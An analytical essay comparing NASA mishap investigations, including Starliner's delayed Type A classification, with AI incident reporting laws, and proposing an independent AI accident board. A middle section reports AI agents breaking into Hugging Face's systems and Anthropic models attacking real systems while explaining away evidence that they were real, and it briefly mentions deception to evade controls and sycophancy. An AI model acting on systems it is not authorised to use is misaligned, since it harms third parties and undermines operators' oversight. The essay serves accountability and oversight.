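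For a mishap in space, the head of the NASA mission directorate that runs the flight normally classifies the mishap and appoints the investigation board. The Administrator can appoint the board instead for a Type A mishap. NASA's chief of safety has to agree to the classification, the approach and the choice of board members.

Before the board starts work, a response team photographs the scene, collects written statements from witnesses and impounds the evidence. The board includes specialists in safety and in human factors, the study of how people make mistakes. A non-voting official checks that the board follows the rules.

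Investigators ask why each event happened, then why its cause happened. They stop when they reach the organisation's own decisions, run out of data or find a cause that NASA can't correct. French warns that a board hasn't found all the causes if it recommends that people follow an existing rule. A board that finds a test was dropped therefore has to ask why dropping it seemed reasonable.

Under the 2006 rules, NASA may not use a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action, which makes it easier for witnesses to admit that they took shortcuts. Senior officials endorse the finished report and authorise its release. NASA then assigns people to make the corrections and checks that they have done so.

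These investigations identify missing tests. French cites the Genesis mission in her personal list of recurring causes. Its capsule brought back solar wind particles in 2004 but crashed in Utah because its parachutes never opened. The sensors that should have triggered them were upside down, and the project had skipped a test that could have revealed this. French also cites DART, a spacecraft that collided with its target satellite in 2005, as a case of schedule pressure and skipped testing.

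It is harder to show that the prospect of a public report stops managers from cutting tests, because nobody investigates a decision to keep a test. Both these failures came after the detailed public reports on Mars Polar Lander, although engineers had designed much of Genesis before those reports.

### Why NASA took so long to classify Starliner's flight

Starliner's crewed flight met the Type A mishap criteria in two ways. The capsule temporarily lost full control near the space station, and the cost eventually reached about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline. The loss of control was obvious on the day, but NASA did not declare a mishap until 19 February 2026, more than 20 months later.

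Jared Isaacman told NASA's staff that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026). The Commercial Crew Program had at first investigated itself.

*We almost did have a really terrible day* (Wall, 2026) notes that the lines between NASA's classes are clear. They didn't help here because nobody outside the programme insisted on applying them. Under the 2006 rules, the official who classifies a flight is also responsible for the success of the programme behind it. Other senior officials can raise the class, but Isaacman told reporters that leadership had failed at several levels, "right up to the administrator of NASA", according to The Space Review.

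#### What the delay changed

A Type A classification requires an independent investigation and the Administrator's attention, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Without that classification, the independent review of Starliner's flight began only in February 2025, nearly five months after the capsule's return, as ArcaMax noted. Witnesses had to recall meetings from the previous summer. An earlier start would not have preserved the faulty thrusters for inspection, because they were on the service module, which Starliner discards before landing and which burns up in the atmosphere.

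The delay may have done more harm while the astronauts were still in space. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that the lack of a declaration left NASA and Boeing staff confused about who could make decisions and who was responsible for the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, thought a prompt declaration after docking would have "dramatically improved" how NASA decided on the crew's return.

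The formal mishap declaration made less difference to the final report, because the independent team had finished its work three months earlier and NASA accepted that work as the required investigation. A formal label also doesn't guarantee a thorough inquiry. NASA designated Starliner's 2019 flight a high-visibility close call, a label it had used about 24 times since 2004, yet the thruster problem remained unsolved.

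NASA delayed its next crewed flight after publishing the report. In early February 2026, it was still considering flying a crew late that year. By September, it had postponed the crewed flight until 2028 because of further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). The unfinished engineering would probably have caused a delay anyway, but flying a crew without finishing that work would have been much harder once NASA had told the public that the propulsion system was not fully qualified.

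The safety panel wants NASA to rewrite its rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that threatens a crew or spacecraft. A year before the panel published this recommendation, NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) had described a new edition of the rules as nearly complete. Clearer wording would make a declaration harder to avoid, and it would work better if someone who doesn't depend on the programme's success had to make the first decision.

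### Do the lessons last?

NASA publications suggest that lessons about hardware last longer than lessons about behaviour. Engineers redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and it did not cause another accident. But in his essay for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, Chaikin describes the "shocking swiftness" with which the agency lost the accident's other lessons before Columbia.

He also finds misplaced confidence before the Apollo fire of 1967. Two earlier types of capsule had used pure oxygen without a fire, so many people at NASA believed Apollo could do the same. President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing was approaching, and the spacecraft's manager did not consider the danger real enough to justify slowing down.

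French's slides from March 2021, three years before Starliner's crewed flight, already include two of its problems. She lists confusion about insight and oversight of contractors among the recurring causes of mishaps. She also cites the Commercial Crew Program as an example of schedule slip, because its software took years to develop instead of the planned months. She warns that such delays give people time to leave and take their knowledge of the programme with them.

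NASA was therefore teaching these lessons to its staff while one of its largest programmes was failing to apply them. The next manager can learn from a published finding, but someone with authority still has to change the contract or add the test to the plan, and then keep that change when money is short.

NASA may also lose lessons as experienced staff leave. The safety panel reported that people left the agency in 2025 at a rate not seen in years. It projected a workforce of roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960.

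### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later, on 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, summarises Anthropic's findings. A testing partner had misconfigured test environments that were supposed to be isolated, leaving them connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation and were running without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It also found that they had kept to their assigned exercises and not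 hidden what they did.

NASA would not treat incidents like these as ordinary test damage, because the effects reached other people's property. Its investigators would also look beyond the misconfiguration and ask who was supposed to check the isolation before a model ran without its usual safeguards, whether anyone had planned that check, and whether a deadline had affected it.

As Nordqvist points out, these are the developer's own findings. Anthropic engaged METR to investigate independently. METR and Redwood Research had already done the same for the Hugging Face incident, on terms that OpenAI set. To test Helen Toner's view that haste caused such incidents, investigators would need the developers' schedules, test plans and internal messages, which an invited evaluator can't demand.

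Both companies still deserve some credit for publishing their accounts, but a company is unlikely to keep a break-in secret when the victim may discover it. Voluntary disclosure is much less dependable when a failure stays inside the company, such as when a model falsifies research data and an employee notices before release.

### What the law requires

New laws will replace part of this voluntary system. They set deadlines for reporting incidents to a government, but none requires a public investigation like NASA's.

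| Rule | Deadline for the developer | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state, which is creating an AI office in its Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
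| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" under the act, and between 2 and 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

California's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many of the failures that have worried people most. It covers harm that meets the same catastrophic threshold as the law's whistleblower protections. It also covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

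A developer would therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company, injured nobody and caused $5 million in damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer. At NASA, the same loss would exceed the threshold for a Type A mishap. California's financial threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, 500 times NASA's threshold for Type A.

The EU's code comes closer to covering such an event because it requires developers to send a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model not yet released in Europe.

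The public will see little of this information. California exempts the reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. The EU has no general duty to publish incident reports. Governments have good reasons to protect sensitive details, but a developer that cut a test doesn't have to fear public criticism if nobody can connect the incident with the company.

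### An accident investigator for AI

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can subpoena evidence and testimony, but it can't write regulations or fine anyone. Manufacturers can provide technical experts but not lawyers, and the board writes its own conclusions. US law bars people from using those conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist an investigation.

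The table compares this model with the arrangements that already exist.

| Arrangement | Who investigates | Who can demand evidence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA mishap board | A board that NASA appoints | NASA, within its own programmes and under its contracts | A report, sometimes with redactions |
| NTSB | An independent government board | The board, by subpoena | A report and much of the evidence |
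| AI developers' incidents in 2026 | The developer, followed by evaluators it invites | The developer controls access | The developer's account and sometimes an outside report |
| California's SB 53 | No dedicated investigator, though the attorney general can enforce the law | The attorney general | A yearly anonymised summary |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The AI Office, with fines for refusal | No general right to incident reports |

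The NTSB has already investigated an accident involving AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found from the car's records that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a gap in the software's requirements similar to the one JPL's board found in Mars Polar Lander. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

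A less encouraging precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major computer break-ins. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe report concluding that Microsoft could have prevented a break-in at the company. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. An AI board would need legal powers and terms of office that officials can't easily end.

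#### Trade secrets and security

Companies would object that investigators could expose how they train their models. NASA faced a similar problem with the Starliner report, and Boeing had a say in what the public could read. The Space Review found heavy redactions in the report's technical sections but fewer in the part about the organisation. This is encouraging for investigations of shortened testing, because test dates and the reasons for dropping tests seldom reveal a valuable design.

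Security is a stronger objection, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. After the DART collision, NASA withheld the full report because of export controls and published only a summary. An AI board could likewise withhold the method of an attack, or delay publishing it until the victims had repaired their systems. Readers would then have to trust the board's summary, so the board should not need the company's permission to publish its conclusions.

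#### No wreckage and no agreed threshold

A language model's failure may leave better evidence than a plane crash. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood had more records than they could read. Investigators can't repeat a plane crash, but a developer that keeps the right checkpoint can run the model again in the same situation, thousands of times if necessary. The model may behave differently because of chance or because it recognises the replay.

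This evidence is easy to lose because a company can routinely delete logs, or replace the model and its monitoring software within days. Investigators would need something like NASA's power to impound evidence, including the authority to order the company to preserve the exact model, its instructions and its test records.

The hardest problem is deciding when to investigate. A financial threshold works better for damaged hardware than for bad advice spread across millions of conversations, and investigating every harmful answer would overwhelm any board. An AI law could instead follow NASA's rule about out-of-control flight, which depends on what happened rather than how much it cost, and require an investigation whenever a model acts on outside systems its operators had not authorised it to use. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents would all have qualified.

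This trigger would not cover failures like GPT-4o's sycophancy, where the model gave people harmful answers while staying within its permitted role. A second trigger could cover any model that a developer withdraws for safety reasons after release. But that would give the developer a reason to leave a faulty model in use, just as concern for Starliner's reputation gave NASA a reason not to declare a mishap. The board would therefore also need the power to open an investigation itself.
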